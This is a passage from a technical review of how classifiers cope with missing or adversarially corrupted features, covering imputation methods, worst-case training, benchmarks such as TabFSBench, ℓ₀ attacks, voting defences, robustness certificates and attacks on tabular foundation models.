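When the training records were complete and 30% of values were missing in use, MIRRAMS beat XGBoost by 12 points. But when 15% of the training values were missing, XGBoost came within about a point of MIRRAMS, and was slightly ahead when nothing was missing in use. Most of XGBoost's weakness therefore seems to come from training on complete records, which engineers can fix by deleting some values at random. Lee and colleagues did not compare MIRRAMS with XGBoost trained with added random deletions, so it is unclear how much the rest of MIRRAMS contributes.

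They argue that their extra masks are enough in principle because the masks can produce any pattern of gaps that might occur in use. But some patterns may be too rare in training to affect the weights. At their masking rate of 20%, ten particular features disappear together about once in ten million masks. They acknowledge that a badly chosen rate can make the training masks a poor match for real gaps.

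Another approach is to change how missing values are filled in. Imputation usually estimates the true value. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, instead train the imputation together with the classifier, so that it fills in values that lead to correct predictions. Their method starts from a standard estimate, such as the feature's average, and learns a correction to it, with a penalty on large corrections.

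The experiments used 36 complete datasets with values artificially removed at different rates in training and testing, and compared the method with the best of five standard imputation methods in each case.

| Missing in training | Missing in testing | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 | 74% |
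| 10% | 70% | +8.7 | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 | 82% |

The results suggest that the method helps when at least half the values are missing in testing. This simpler explanation fits the results better than the one Salvador and colleagues give, which is that the gains come from the size of the mismatch between training and testing. Going from 10% missing values in training to 30% in testing led to a small loss, while going from 30% to 50%, also an increase of 20 points, led to the largest gain. The small losses may partly reflect a strict comparison, since they picked the best standard method for each case by its accuracy on the test data.

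When data were missing in the same way and equally often in training and testing, the method had no clear advantage. It retained 89.3% of the accuracy possible with complete data, compared with 89.0% for filling in missing values with the average. A clinic that loses a few results per patient at a fairly steady rate would gain little from the method.

### When the pattern of gaps changes

A model that receives missingness indicators would presumably do worse when the pattern of missing values changes. Ferrini and colleagues tested this with a simple method that replaces missing values with zeros and gives a graph neural network the indicators as extra features. In training, half the values were missing, and high values were more likely to be missing than low ones. In testing, 0%, 25% or 50% of the values were missing, uniformly at random.

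The change hurt performance, and in most cases the methods did worse with 25% of values missing at random than with 50% missing in the pattern they had trained on. But the method with indicators remained competitive with the others, which don't use the pattern of missing values, and generally kept its lead. The results were similar when the pattern of missing values in training also depended on the label.

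This seems to conflict with the simulations by Rockenschaub and colleagues, in which a model that received the mask did particularly badly after a shift when the features were weakly correlated. One possible reason is that in a graph, an item's neighbours can partly make up for its missing values, so the network needs the indicators less. The datasets were also small, with 430 to 2,000 items and at most 15 features.

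Ferrini and colleagues tested only changes from an informative pattern of missing values to a random one, where the indicators stop being useful. A change that reverses their meaning could do more damage. For example, if staff started skipping the lactate test in emergencies for lack of time, a missing result would point to a very sick patient instead of a healthy one. Random masks in training would not prepare a model for that reversal, because they carry no information about the patient.

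## How much accuracy is lost when features vanish, and how much does robust training save?

The main experiments on worst-case training date from 2006 and 2009 and use linear classifiers. In nearly all of them, robust training beat an ordinary support vector machine once features disappeared. Some of the designs favoured the robust methods, which makes it harder to say how much these methods would help elsewhere. Later benchmarks cover many more models but mostly measure how much accuracy ordinary training loses.

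### Training on 50 emails

Globerson and Roweis tested FDROP, which trains against the worst deletion of K features, on very small training sets because most classifiers overfit such sets. They used 50 images of each digit from the MNIST collection and, for spam, 50 emails. They trained on complete data, then deleted up to 150 pixels from each test image or up to 50 words from each test email.

On the digits, FDROP's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's as features were deleted. On the public Spambase emails, FDROP did better even with nothing deleted, perhaps because the support vector machine had overfitted. Globerson and Roweis also tried 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 words as features. FDROP did better on these for up to about 20 deletions. With more deletions, both classifiers were wrong about 40% of the time, which is the error rate of a filter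 that delivers every email.

The deletions were random, although FDROP trains classifiers to withstand an adversary that picks the most harmful ones. The experiments therefore show that training for worst-case deletions can help with milder, random ones, at least when training data are scarce, but they don't measure how well FDROP works against an adversary.

Globerson and Roweis don't say whether they chose the deleted features only from those that were nonzero, but they probably did. Twenty random deletions from the full list of 185 words would remove only about a tenth of the words in a typical email, which would hardly reduce both classifiers to guessing. Deleting 20 of the words actually present would leave many emails empty.

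The tuning also helped FDROP. For each number of deletions, Globerson and Roweis chose K by testing the classifier on 200 more labelled examples, damaged in the same way as the test set. They tuned the support vector machine the same way, but FDROP had one more setting to adjust, and with K = 0 it is a support vector machine. An engineer rarely has 200 labelled examples of the damage to come, and one who did could add them to the 50 training emails.

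The best K was smaller than the number of deleted features, as one would expect with random deletions. With 50 pixels deleted, for example, the error in telling a 4 from a 7 fell until K reached about 25.

### Two perfect features that disappear

Dekel and colleagues began with a case designed to make an ordinary classifier fail. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 features and a label that a linear rule could predict perfectly, then flipped each label with 20% probability. Next, they added two features that were exact copies of the label. They trained on half of the examples and removed one or both copies from the other half.

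With one copy removed, neither the support vector machine nor the robust linear program made any errors. With both removed, the support vector machine was wrong 47.7% of the time, little better than chance, because it had put almost all its weight on the copies. The linear program was wrong 22% of the time. The flipped labels kept any classifier from getting much below 20%, so robust training eliminated about 26 of the 28 percentage points of avoidable error.

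However, Dekel and colleagues chose settings for the linear program that suited this particular deletion. They gave each copy an importance value of 10 and every other feature a value of 1, and they set the budget to 20, exactly enough to delete both copies. An engineer who knew enough to choose those settings could have trained a support vector machine on the 20 ordinary features and done about as well after the deletion. But that classifier would also be wrong about 20% of the time when the copies were present.

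### Four real datasets

Dekel and colleagues then ran a harsher test than the one in 2006, simulating an adversary that uses each classifier's weights to choose which features to delete. In separate tests, the adversary replaced the chosen features with random values that had the same mean and variance as the real ones. The researchers compared their linear program and capped Perceptron with a support vector machine and a faster version of FDROP.

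| Data | Features | Compared with the support vector machine | Compared with FDROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 10 | Better for deletion, no different for corruption | About the same |
| Spambase emails | 57 | Better | About the same |
| USPS digits | 256 | Better | Better |
| MNIST digits | 784 | Better | Better |

The Perceptron did better than the paper's other method for corruption. The tie on the tumour data isn't surprising, because even a few random values are hard to overcome when there are only 10 features.

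Dekel and colleagues attribute the gains over FDROP to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a classifier that spreads its weight widely can still use the remaining pixels when some are lost. This is plausible, but the importance values offer another explanation. On Spambase, the values were almost equal, so both methods trained against much the same adversary, and they tied. On MNIST, the values were very unequal. The linear program took them into account, but FDROP treats all features alike, so it trained against a different adversary from the one in the test.

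One of their artificial experiments supports this second explanation. They built 40 noisy features from three underlying numbers, so that apart from the noise, any three features were enough to determine the label. Despite this high redundancy, the linear program and FDROP did about equally well when features were deleted, and the linear program did better only when features were corrupted.

On MNIST, Dekel and colleagues gave informative pixels higher importance values, so that deleting them used more of the adversary's budget. They did this because, with equal values, even a small budget let the adversary ruin every classifier, robust or not. Robust training therefore helped on MNIST only after they had limited the adversary's access to the most informative pixels.

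The simulated adversary could also miss the most harmful set of deletions. It ranked features by the harm of deleting them divided by their importance value, then went down the list and deleted each feature whose value still fit within the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, one feature has value 6 and contributes 7 to the margin, and two others each have value 5 and contribute 5. The adversary deletes the first feature, which leaves too little budget for either of the others, so it removes 7 from the margin. Deleting the other two would have removed 10. The true worst-case errors may therefore be somewhat higher than the measured ones when features have unequal values, but the procedure is exact when the values are equal.

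### Twenty-four models with ordinary training

*TabFSBench* (2025) covers 24 models and 12 datasets. Each experiment removes some features from every record, as would happen if a hospital stopped offering certain blood tests. Missing numbers are replaced with the training average, and missing categories with the most common value.

Each loss below is a percentage of the model's accuracy on complete data, averaged over four two-class datasets. A loss of 6.5% could be a fall from 80% to 74.8%. The ranks compare all 24 models. LightGBM, like CatBoost, combines many decision trees. TabLLM and UniPredict are language models adapted to tables, and the other three are neural networks.

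| Model | Rank with all features | Loss with 20% gone | Loss with 60% gone | Rank with 60% gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 | 16.1% | 30.1% | 24 |
| CatBoost | 2 | 3.5% | 15.5% | 5 |
| LightGBM | 5 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 22 |
| SAINT | 8 | 1.6% | 7.2% | 2 |
| TabLLM | 9 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 3 |
| UniPredict | 15 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 1 |
| TabTransformer | 24 | 1.6% | 7.8% | 20 |

ModernNCA was the most accurate model on complete data but the least accurate when 60% of the features were missing. TabLLM and UniPredict lost little accuracy and rose to near the top of the ranking. TabTransformer lost almost as little as SAINT but started with such low accuracy that it still ranked 20th.

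The four regression datasets show this even more clearly. With 60% of the features gone, CatBoost's typical error grew by 92%, while that of DANets, a neural network, grew by 0.4%. CatBoost was still the most accurate of the 20 models that can do regression. DANets ranked 19th despite its small loss, because it was poor to begin with.

A small loss of accuracy can be misleading, as results on a dataset of 1,000 bank customers show. Five models that sorted the customers into good and bad credit risks were right for the same 69.5% of customers with all features present and with nine tenths of the features missing, presumably because they called every customer a good risk in both cases. TabLLM did worse than this constant answer even on complete data, where it was right 63.0% of the time.

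Accuracy can also fail to show a real loss in performance. SAINT was one of those five models, but its scores did rank customers by risk. Removing the most relevant feature lowered its AUROC from 0.732 to 0.688 but left its accuracy unchanged.

On the same data, XGBoost's accuracy fell and then rose as features were removed in order of relevance. It was 75.0% on complete records, 44.8% with 30% of the features gone, and 72.3% with 90% gone. At 30%, labeling every applicant a good risk would have been more accurate. When nearly all features are replaced by averages, the records look alike, and XGBoost predicts the more common class for almost all of them. When fewer are replaced, the remaining values can lead to wrong predictions, much as in the earlier numerical example, where deleting one feature brought back an error that the feature had been correcting.

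LightGBM kept 71.7% accuracy on the credit data when the most relevant 60% of the features were removed, while TabLLM fell to 57.5%. LightGBM's advantage was much larger on Nomao, a dataset for deciding whether two business listings describe the same place. Many of Nomao's 118 features measure how similar the two listings are. With 60% of all the features removed, LightGBM's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 95.8%, while TabLLM's fell from 95.9% to 61.6%. The averages in the table are therefore not enough to choose which kind of model to use for a particular dataset.

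### One feature can account for most of the loss

*TabFSBench* includes a heart disease dataset with 918 patients and 11 features. With every feature present, CatBoost classified 87.9% of patients correctly. Losing one feature at random lowered this to 85.1% on average, but losing the most relevant one lowered it to 66.3%. TabPFN, a neural network, fell only from 86.2% to 81.7% without that feature. Averaging over random deletions would therefore understate CatBoost's dependence on a single feature.

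Across all the datasets, the drop in accuracy grew roughly in line with the total correlation between the missing features and the label. Removing the least relevant features sometimes improved accuracy slightly. Correlation with the label is therefore an easy-to-compute first guess at which features need protecting, though it doesn't show whether other features could make up for their loss.

The value used to fill in a missing feature can matter more than the choice of model. With more than half of the heart features missing, a simple neural network classified 61.6% of patients correctly when the gaps were filled with zeros and 79.2% when they were filled with training averages. For CatBoost, which has built-in handling for missing values, using averages raised accuracy only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Engineers can change the fill value without retraining the model, so this is worth trying before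 any special training method.

Some of the remaining loss is also avoidable. Models trained only on the features still available did consistently better than models trained on all features and then given averages for the missing ones. That gap is the most that better preparation could recover for the models trained on all features, and the rest of their loss comes from missing information. Retraining on the remaining features is the obvious remedy when a hospital permanently drops a test, but it is less practical when every patient lacks different results.

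Another set of results looks too high. CAAFE, a tool that uses a language model to write new features, raised CatBoost's accuracy on the heart data to 83.2% with all 11 original features removed. Without those features, every record is identical, so no model's accuracy can exceed the share of patients in the larger class. The new features must still have contained information from the values that were supposed to be missing.

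### Newer models for tables

Many recent models for tables are *foundation models*. They are trained in advance on many tables, then take a new labelled dataset as input and make predictions without further training. The original TabPFN, an early example, lost 4.8% of its accuracy in the two-class tests with 20% of the features gone and 16.5% with 60% gone, about as much as CatBoost.

Recent studies have mostly tested TabPFN's successors and competitors on other problems. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares nine of them on data from new populations, such as voters in a different region. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) finds that TabPFN's performance stays high when the data include irrelevant or correlated features and wrong labels, but this doesn't show how well it performs when useful features are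 missing. *End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses *TabFSBench*, but to examine how far a new model, TACO, can compress its training data.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) deducts a point from TabPFN v2 for its difficulties with missing features, citing *TabFSBench*. TabPFN 2.5 and TabICL lose no point, apparently because no comparable finding exists for them, so the lack of a deduction may not mean they are more robust.

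### Choosing a classifier on the right kind of gaps

Engineers usually train several classifiers and keep the one that does best on *validation data*, labelled examples held back from training. If values are missing in a different pattern in the validation data than after deployment, they may keep the wrong classifier. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, measured the resulting loss in performance on 64 datasets of time series, such as sensor readings.

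Three classifiers were trained on complete series. Between 5% and 30% of the readings were then removed from the validation and test data, either at scattered points or in one continuous block, and each gap was filled with a straight line. Both patterns removed the same number of readings. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on each class.

| Gaps in validation | Gaps in use | Chosen classifier | Best of the three |
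|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Scattered | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| Block | Scattered | 77.6% | 81.5% |
| Block | Block | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| Scattered | Block | 67.4% | 70.4% |

Validating on the wrong pattern of missing readings lowered accuracy by 1.14 percentage points on average, and lowered it on 49 of the 64 datasets. The loss was not measurable with 5% of readings missing, but was 2.46 points with 30% missing. Almost all of it occurred when validation used blocks of missing readings but the gaps in use were scattered. The MiniRocket classifier was usually the best for scattered gaps, and validation on blocks led to choosing it less often. The reverse mistake did little harm because MiniRocket was also nearly the best for blocks.

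Validating with the wrong pattern of gaps is more misleading about how well the chosen classifier will work. A classifier chosen on scattered gaps scored 79.4% when the gaps in use were scattered and 67.4% when they came in blocks. An engineer who tested only scattered gaps would overestimate its score on blocks by about 12 points. Matching the amount of missing data isn't enough if a sensor tends to fail for an hour at a time, because those gaps come in blocks.

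Zhao and colleagues recommend giving the validation data the same pattern of gaps as the deployment data, or comparing the classifiers under several patterns when that pattern is unknown. The exact accuracy losses depend on their three classifiers and on the straight-line filling. Their gaps were also unrelated to the readings and the labels, unlike many gaps in medical records. Even when the validation gaps followed the right pattern, the chosen classifier averaged more than 2 points below the best one, partly because the validation sets were small.

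### Replaying a known failure on old records

Once a system is running, engineers often know that something has broken but not how much harm it does. The correct labels may not arrive for weeks. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the failure on older records whose labels are already known:

1. Measure how often the failure occurs in the current data.
2. Cause it equally often in the old records, and fill the gaps as the live system does.
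3. Give more weight to old records that resemble the current population, using only features that the failure hasn't affected.
4. Run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

For example, suppose 4% of a hospital's old records lack a lactate result and 28% of its current ones do. The share with a result has fallen from 96% to 72%, a ratio of 0.75, so the engineer deletes a random quarter of the results in the old records, following the method of Zhou and colleagues. The engineer can then estimate how much accuracy a repair would restore by repeating the test with the same weights but without the extra deletions.

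Leest and colleagues tried this on real datasets with simulated failures. In the missing-data tests, they removed either one feature from half or all of the records, or a group of features from a quarter or half of the records. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the estimate takes into account | Twelve public datasets | Music subscribers | Loans |
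|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, accuracy assumed unchanged | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| The failure only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| The change in population only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Accounting for both the feature failures and the change in population gave the best estimates of accuracy. For the model that predicts which music subscribers will cancel, most of the improvement came from accounting for the change in population. The failures themselves changed accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.6 points on average, far less than losing the most relevant heart feature did. Many everyday faults may therefore do little harm, and a test like this helps find the harmful ones.

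Leest and colleagues also followed the subscriber model through twelve weeks with several simulated faults at once. In week 6, a failed lookup removed the profiles of many users, but repairing it would have helped little. An incorrect conversion of payment types did more damage. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 that the simulated faults had not caused.

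The main experiments assume that engineers have identified every failure correctly. When some of several simultaneous failures went unnoticed, the estimates got worse but were still useful. The simulated gaps were also random. If doctors have stopped ordering lactate tests for patients who look well, deleting a random quarter of the old results would not reproduce the real gaps. The engineer would have to delete results mainly from patients who looked well, which is possible only if the records show which patients those were.

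Replaying failures is less useful against a spammer, who adapts to each new filter. The earlier test on held-out emails works better in that case because it computes the worst deletions for each candidate filter.

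## Can the protection extend to arbitrary false values and to nonlinear models?

False values can do more harm than deletions, and the harm is unlimited if the values can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a spam filter counts how often each word occurs and gives "minutes", a word typical of office mail, a weight of −0.1. A spam message that scores 3.5 gets through if the sender adds the word 40 times, because its score falls to −0.5. If the weight were reduced to −0.01, the sender could still get the message through by adding the word 400 times.

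An *ℓ₀ attack* can change up to l features of an input, each by any amount. It is named after the ℓ₀ "norm", which counts the nonzero entries in a list. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, point out that even with l = 1, no linear classifier can do better than a coin toss if the two classes are equally common. If any feature has a nonzero weight, the adversary can force a wrong answer by changing that feature enough, and if all the weights are zero, the classifier always gives the same answer. Spreading the weight over many features therefore no longer helps.

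The problem is much milder if every feature has a limited range, such as 0 to 1. It is then easy to compute how much changing one feature can reduce the margin, and the worst attack changes the l features with the largest possible reductions. The most harmful value is always at one end of the range, so FDROP, the worst-case training method for deletion, needs only one more constraint per feature of each example to cover this case. Engineers can often impose such limits, for instance by recording only whether a word occurs.

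### Trimming the largest contributions

When the range is unlimited, Delgosha and colleagues drop the k largest and k smallest contributions before adding up the score, where k is the number of features the adversary can change. Suppose nine features each contribute 1, for a score of 9, and an adversary changes one so that it contributes −100. The ordinary score falls to −92, but dropping the largest and smallest contributions leaves seven features and a score of 7.

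They prove that the trimmed score after an attack differs from the original full score by at most 8k times the largest contribution in the untampered input. Trimming therefore works best when the evidence consists of many small contributions, and using a very informative feature can make the classifier less robust. In one of their examples, applied to a million features, one feature is ten times as informative as each of the others. A classifier that uses this feature can withstand roughly 100 changes, while one that ignores it can withstand roughly 1,000, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors.

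There is also a limit to how many changed features any classifier can tolerate. Suppose each of 10,000 features follows a bell curve whose centre differs very slightly between the two classes, so that the best classifier is wrong on 16% of clean inputs. An adversary can change a feature in about 0.8% of inputs to give it the same distribution in both classes, so that it carries no information about the label. Doing this to every feature takes only about 80 changes per input on average. In general, the number of changes needed grows with the square root of the number of features.

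Delgosha and colleagues prove that trimming comes close to this limit as the number of features goes to infinity, and *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the result beyond bell curves. But the guarantee is useless for ordinary numbers of features. With 10,000 features and only one changed, their upper bound on the error rate is 61%.

Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, trimmed the sums in the first layer of a neural network and also trained the network on attacked images. On the MNIST digits, the trimmed network classified 98.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.3% for an ordinary network. An untrimmed network trained on attacked images got none right when the attack could change three pixels.

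The trimmed network's accuracy depended heavily on how many attempts the attack could make. With eight pixels changed, the network classified 85.9% of images correctly when the attack was limited to 300 attempts per image, but only 58.8% when the limit was 5,000. A longer or more effective search might lower this further, so experiments like this one can only give an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack.

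### Voting among classifiers with different features

*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that comes with a guarantee and works with any kind of classifier. The method trains many classifiers, each on a small subset of the features, and takes a majority vote. A false value in one feature, however extreme, can affect only the classifiers that use that feature.

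In the simplest version no two classifiers share a feature. Suppose there are 15 classifiers and they vote 11 to 4 for the correct label. Three false values can change at most three votes, which leaves the result at 8 to 7. A fourth could reverse it. In general, each changed vote reduces the lead by at most two, so the result is safe if

votes for the correct label − most votes for any other label > 2c

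where c is the number of classifiers the adversary can affect.

To bound the error rate, an engineer runs the vote on m clean test examples not used in training and finds the share f that fail this condition. The true error rate under attack exceeds f + ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). This is the same inequality as in the earlier test on held-out emails, so 1,000 examples again give a margin of about 4 percentage points. The engineer doesn't need to search for the worst attack, because the bound holds even if every affected classifier votes in the most harmful way.

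In one test, they used 409 features and 25 classifiers to tell whether a printed character was in italics. The error rate was about 6% on clean data, and the vote counts showed that it would be at most 10% no matter which five features were corrupted.

### The cost of giving each classifier fewer features

Dividing the features among more classifiers lets the vote withstand more false values, but gives each classifier less information. Doubling the number of false values the vote can withstand requires roughly halving the number of features per classifier. If the 57 features of the Spambase emails were divided among 15 classifiers, each classifier would have about four.

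Letting the subsets overlap helps only a little. With 900 features and 100 per classifier, nine classifiers that share no features still have an unaffected majority after four false values. With a classifier for every possible set of 100 features, 55% would remain unaffected after five false values but only 49% after six. Mesterharm and colleagues prove that no other arrangement with at least 100 features per classifier does better. Training all of these classifiers is impossible, so they also test random samples of 500 subsets.

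They compared voting with a single random forest, which combines many decision trees, on eight datasets. The simulated attack was fairly weak. It chose informative features more often and moved each chosen feature to an extreme value on the other side of its average, without using information about the classifier.

One dataset involved identifying what a small computer was doing from its radio emissions at 1,024 frequencies. As the number of corrupted features grew, the single forest's error rate rose to nearly half, while voting did much better. In another dataset, on detecting attacks by hijacked household devices, voting withstood about twice as many false values as the single forest before making many errors.

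Voting helped less on data with few features. For US census records with 68 features, three classifiers worked best, but one false value could then change the result unless the vote was unanimous. For a forest survey with 54 features, voting helped when one or two values were false. With more false values, every method did worse than always predicting the most common type of forest. Mesterharm and colleagues left out datasets in which some features were clearly calculated from others, because one false value could then affect several classifiers.

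The method fails altogether when the label depends on a combination of features that nothing else can replace. Suppose the label is positive only if three particular features out of 1,000 are all present. For half the classifiers to have all three, each would need about 793 of the features. Almost any false value would then affect most of the classifiers. No other method would help in this case either, because changing one of the three features can make a positive example identical to a negative one.

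### Certified numbers of false values

A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change the prediction for a particular input. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain certificates by having one neural network classify many copies of the same image and taking a vote. They hide all but a few randomly chosen pixels in each copy, and they train the network on images masked the same way.

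On MNIST, the method keeps 45 of the 784 pixels in each masked image. If an adversary has changed eight pixels, at least one of them appears in about 38% of the masked images. The attack leaves the other 62% unchanged, so if the correct label gets more than 88% of the votes on the clean image, it still gets more than half after the attack. The method samples 10,000 masks instead of trying them all, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

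The network's input encodes hidden pixels differently from black, white or grey ones, which serves the same purpose as a missingness indicator. Another method, which filled the hidden pixels with random values, could certify robustness to only four changed pixels on MNIST, while this one could certify eight.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, return to separate classifiers that share no features, a method they call *feature partition aggregation*. Its certificates are deterministic, and they also hold if the adversary has altered the same features throughout the training data, as someone who controls a sensor might.

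With more than two classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd add a run-off between the two labels with the most votes. Every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so those that first chose another label still affect the result. On MNIST, the method could certify at least half the images against changes to 12 pixels with the run-off, up from 9 without it.

The table gives the accuracy on clean data and the number of changes certified for at least half of the test inputs, counting misclassified inputs as failures. A temperature prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a house price prediction if it is within 15%.

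| Data | Features | Method | Certified changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | Levine and Feizi | 8 | 96.7% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 10 | 96.1% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 12 | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,024 | Levine and Feizi | 7 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,024 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 10 | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,024 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 13 | 62.4% |
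| ImageNet photographs | 50,176 | Levine and Feizi | 16 | 61.0% |
| Temperatures | 128 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 1 | 85.3% |
| Temperatures | 128 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 4 | 76.1% |
| House prices | 352 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 1 | 84.6% |
| House prices | 352 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 3 | 65.5% |

The unprotected networks that Levine and Feizi use for comparison correctly classify 99.1% of the MNIST digits, 93.0% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 76.2% of the ImageNet photographs. Certification therefore reduces accuracy only a little on simple digits. On CIFAR-10, protecting against changes to about 1% of the pixels lowers accuracy by about 15 to 30 percentage points. For house prices, certifying against three changes instead of one lowers it by another 19 points.

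Certificates can also understate how robust a classifier is. A standard attack had to change 31 pixels to defeat Levine and Feizi's classifier on a typical digit, although the certificate covered only eight. The minimum number of pixels an attacker must change is somewhere between the two.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method is also much faster. It certifies a CIFAR-10 prediction in about 7 milliseconds, while an improved version of randomized ablation takes about 5 seconds.

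### Losing a whole sensor

A failed camera or a contaminated blood sample corrupts many features at once, so a budget that counts individual features is a poor fit. The damage depends on how many classifiers use features from the failed source. Suppose a system has five sensors with 20 features each, and ten classifiers with ten features each. One bad sensor can corrupt all ten votes if every classifier uses features from every sensor, but only two votes if each classifier uses a single sensor, with two classifiers per sensor. In the second case, a vote of 8 to 2 would fall to 6 to 4 at worst.

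Mesterharm and colleagues similarly recommend giving features calculated from one another to the same classifier. If each classifier uses only one sensor's features, however, none can combine evidence from different sensors, such as a shape in a camera image and a distance from radar. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest dividing features at random as a first choice, but this would spread each sensor's features over many classifiers and leave the vote vulnerable to the loss of one sensor.

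Knowing that a sensor has failed also helps, because the system can then leave out the classifiers that depend on it. Leaving out a correct vote reduces the lead by one, whereas a correct vote that changes to the wrong label reduces it by two. In the vote of 11 to 4, the correct label would still win if six of its votes were left out, but only if no more than three changed.

Neither paper tests the loss of an entire sensor. The closest test is Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment with damaged patches in CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained 180 classifiers, each on five or six pixels spread across the image, and certified 41.6% of predictions against changes to any 24 pixels. An earlier method designed for patches certified 72.7% when the 24 pixels formed a rectangle of the most favourable shape, but none for the least favourable. For a five-by-five square, the best method designed for patches certified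 60.0%, compared with 41.0% for Hammoudeh and Lowd's.

Engineers who know which features fail together can therefore get considerably better protection, but they lose it if the failure takes another form. This approach suits sensors better than spam filtering, because the sensors' wiring shows which features depend on the same part.

### Checking networks and trees without a vote

Another approach is to train an ordinary model and then try to prove that no small set of changes alters a given prediction. This is hard for a neural network because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. An image of 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels to check.

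*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking every possible attack individually. It replaces the network with a linear function that never exceeds the network's true margin for any permitted image. Because pixel values have a limited range, it can find the worst attack on this function by adding up the five largest drops that changing single pixels can cause. If the function stays positive under that attack, the prediction is safe.

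If the bound doesn't prove the image safe, the program can split the problem into cases. There might be one case for each pixel, in which that pixel and at most four others have changed. The bound is tighter in each case, and proving a case safe also settles every smaller case within it. If a case that specifies all five changed pixels is still undecided, an exact solver either proves it safe or finds a successful attack.

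They tested the program on 13 networks for small images. With five changed pixels, it completed a proof for 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier program, and took 75 seconds on average. On convolutional networks, it completed a proof for 85.9% of cases, compared with 61.4% for the earlier program, and took 151 seconds on average.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) had already made such proofs about three times as fast on the hardest benchmarks. It describes the smallest convex set that contains every permitted image. In effect, this lets the adversary make fractional changes that add up to the budget, much as FDROP allows fractional deletions.

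Decision trees only compare each value with thresholds, so an enormous value does no more harm than one just past the last threshold. If every tree has only one split, the features contribute separately to the score, and the worst attack again corrupts the features that can lower the score the most. *On ℓₚ-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that checking whether a prediction survives this attack takes time proportional to the size of the model.

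Deeper trees combine features, which makes the problem much harder. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) cites a proof that finding a successful ℓ₀ attack on a forest is NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work for every forest. It proposes faster checks that certify some safe predictions but miss others. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) instead uses an extension of LightGBM to restrict the trees during training, so that exact checks run quickly in practice.

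### Attacks on foundation models for tables

The evidence on the newest models for tabular data comes from attacks rather than proofs. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFN v2, TabICL and several older models on three datasets. Their attack limited the total distance a record could move, rather than the number of features changed, as an ℓ₀ attack would. It also kept the records plausible, for example by ruling out negative salaries.

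The table shows *recall*, the percentage of positive cases that the model identifies, before and after the attack. STG is an older neural network.

| Model | Credit applications | Phishing addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
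| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost, and STG was the most robust on all three datasets. A longer search did more damage, as it did with the trimmed network. On the phishing data, the foundation models' recall fell by more than half when the search increased from 50 to 200 steps.

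An adversary doesn't always need access to the model it attacks. On the credit data, records altered to fool VIME, another neural network, reduced TabPFN v2's recall to 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore give little protection if an adversary can train a similar model on similar data.

Foundation models take labelled examples as input, so Djilani and colleagues could defend them without changing their weights, by replacing some of those examples with attacked versions that kept the correct labels. In the best case, this raised recall under attack on the credit data from 9.9% to 41.2%. STG reached 81.5% after ordinary training on attacked examples, higher than its 66.0% on clean data without that training. The extra training must have made STG label more applications as positive, and recall doesn't measure how many false alarms this caused.

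## Do spammers behave like the adversary in the theory?

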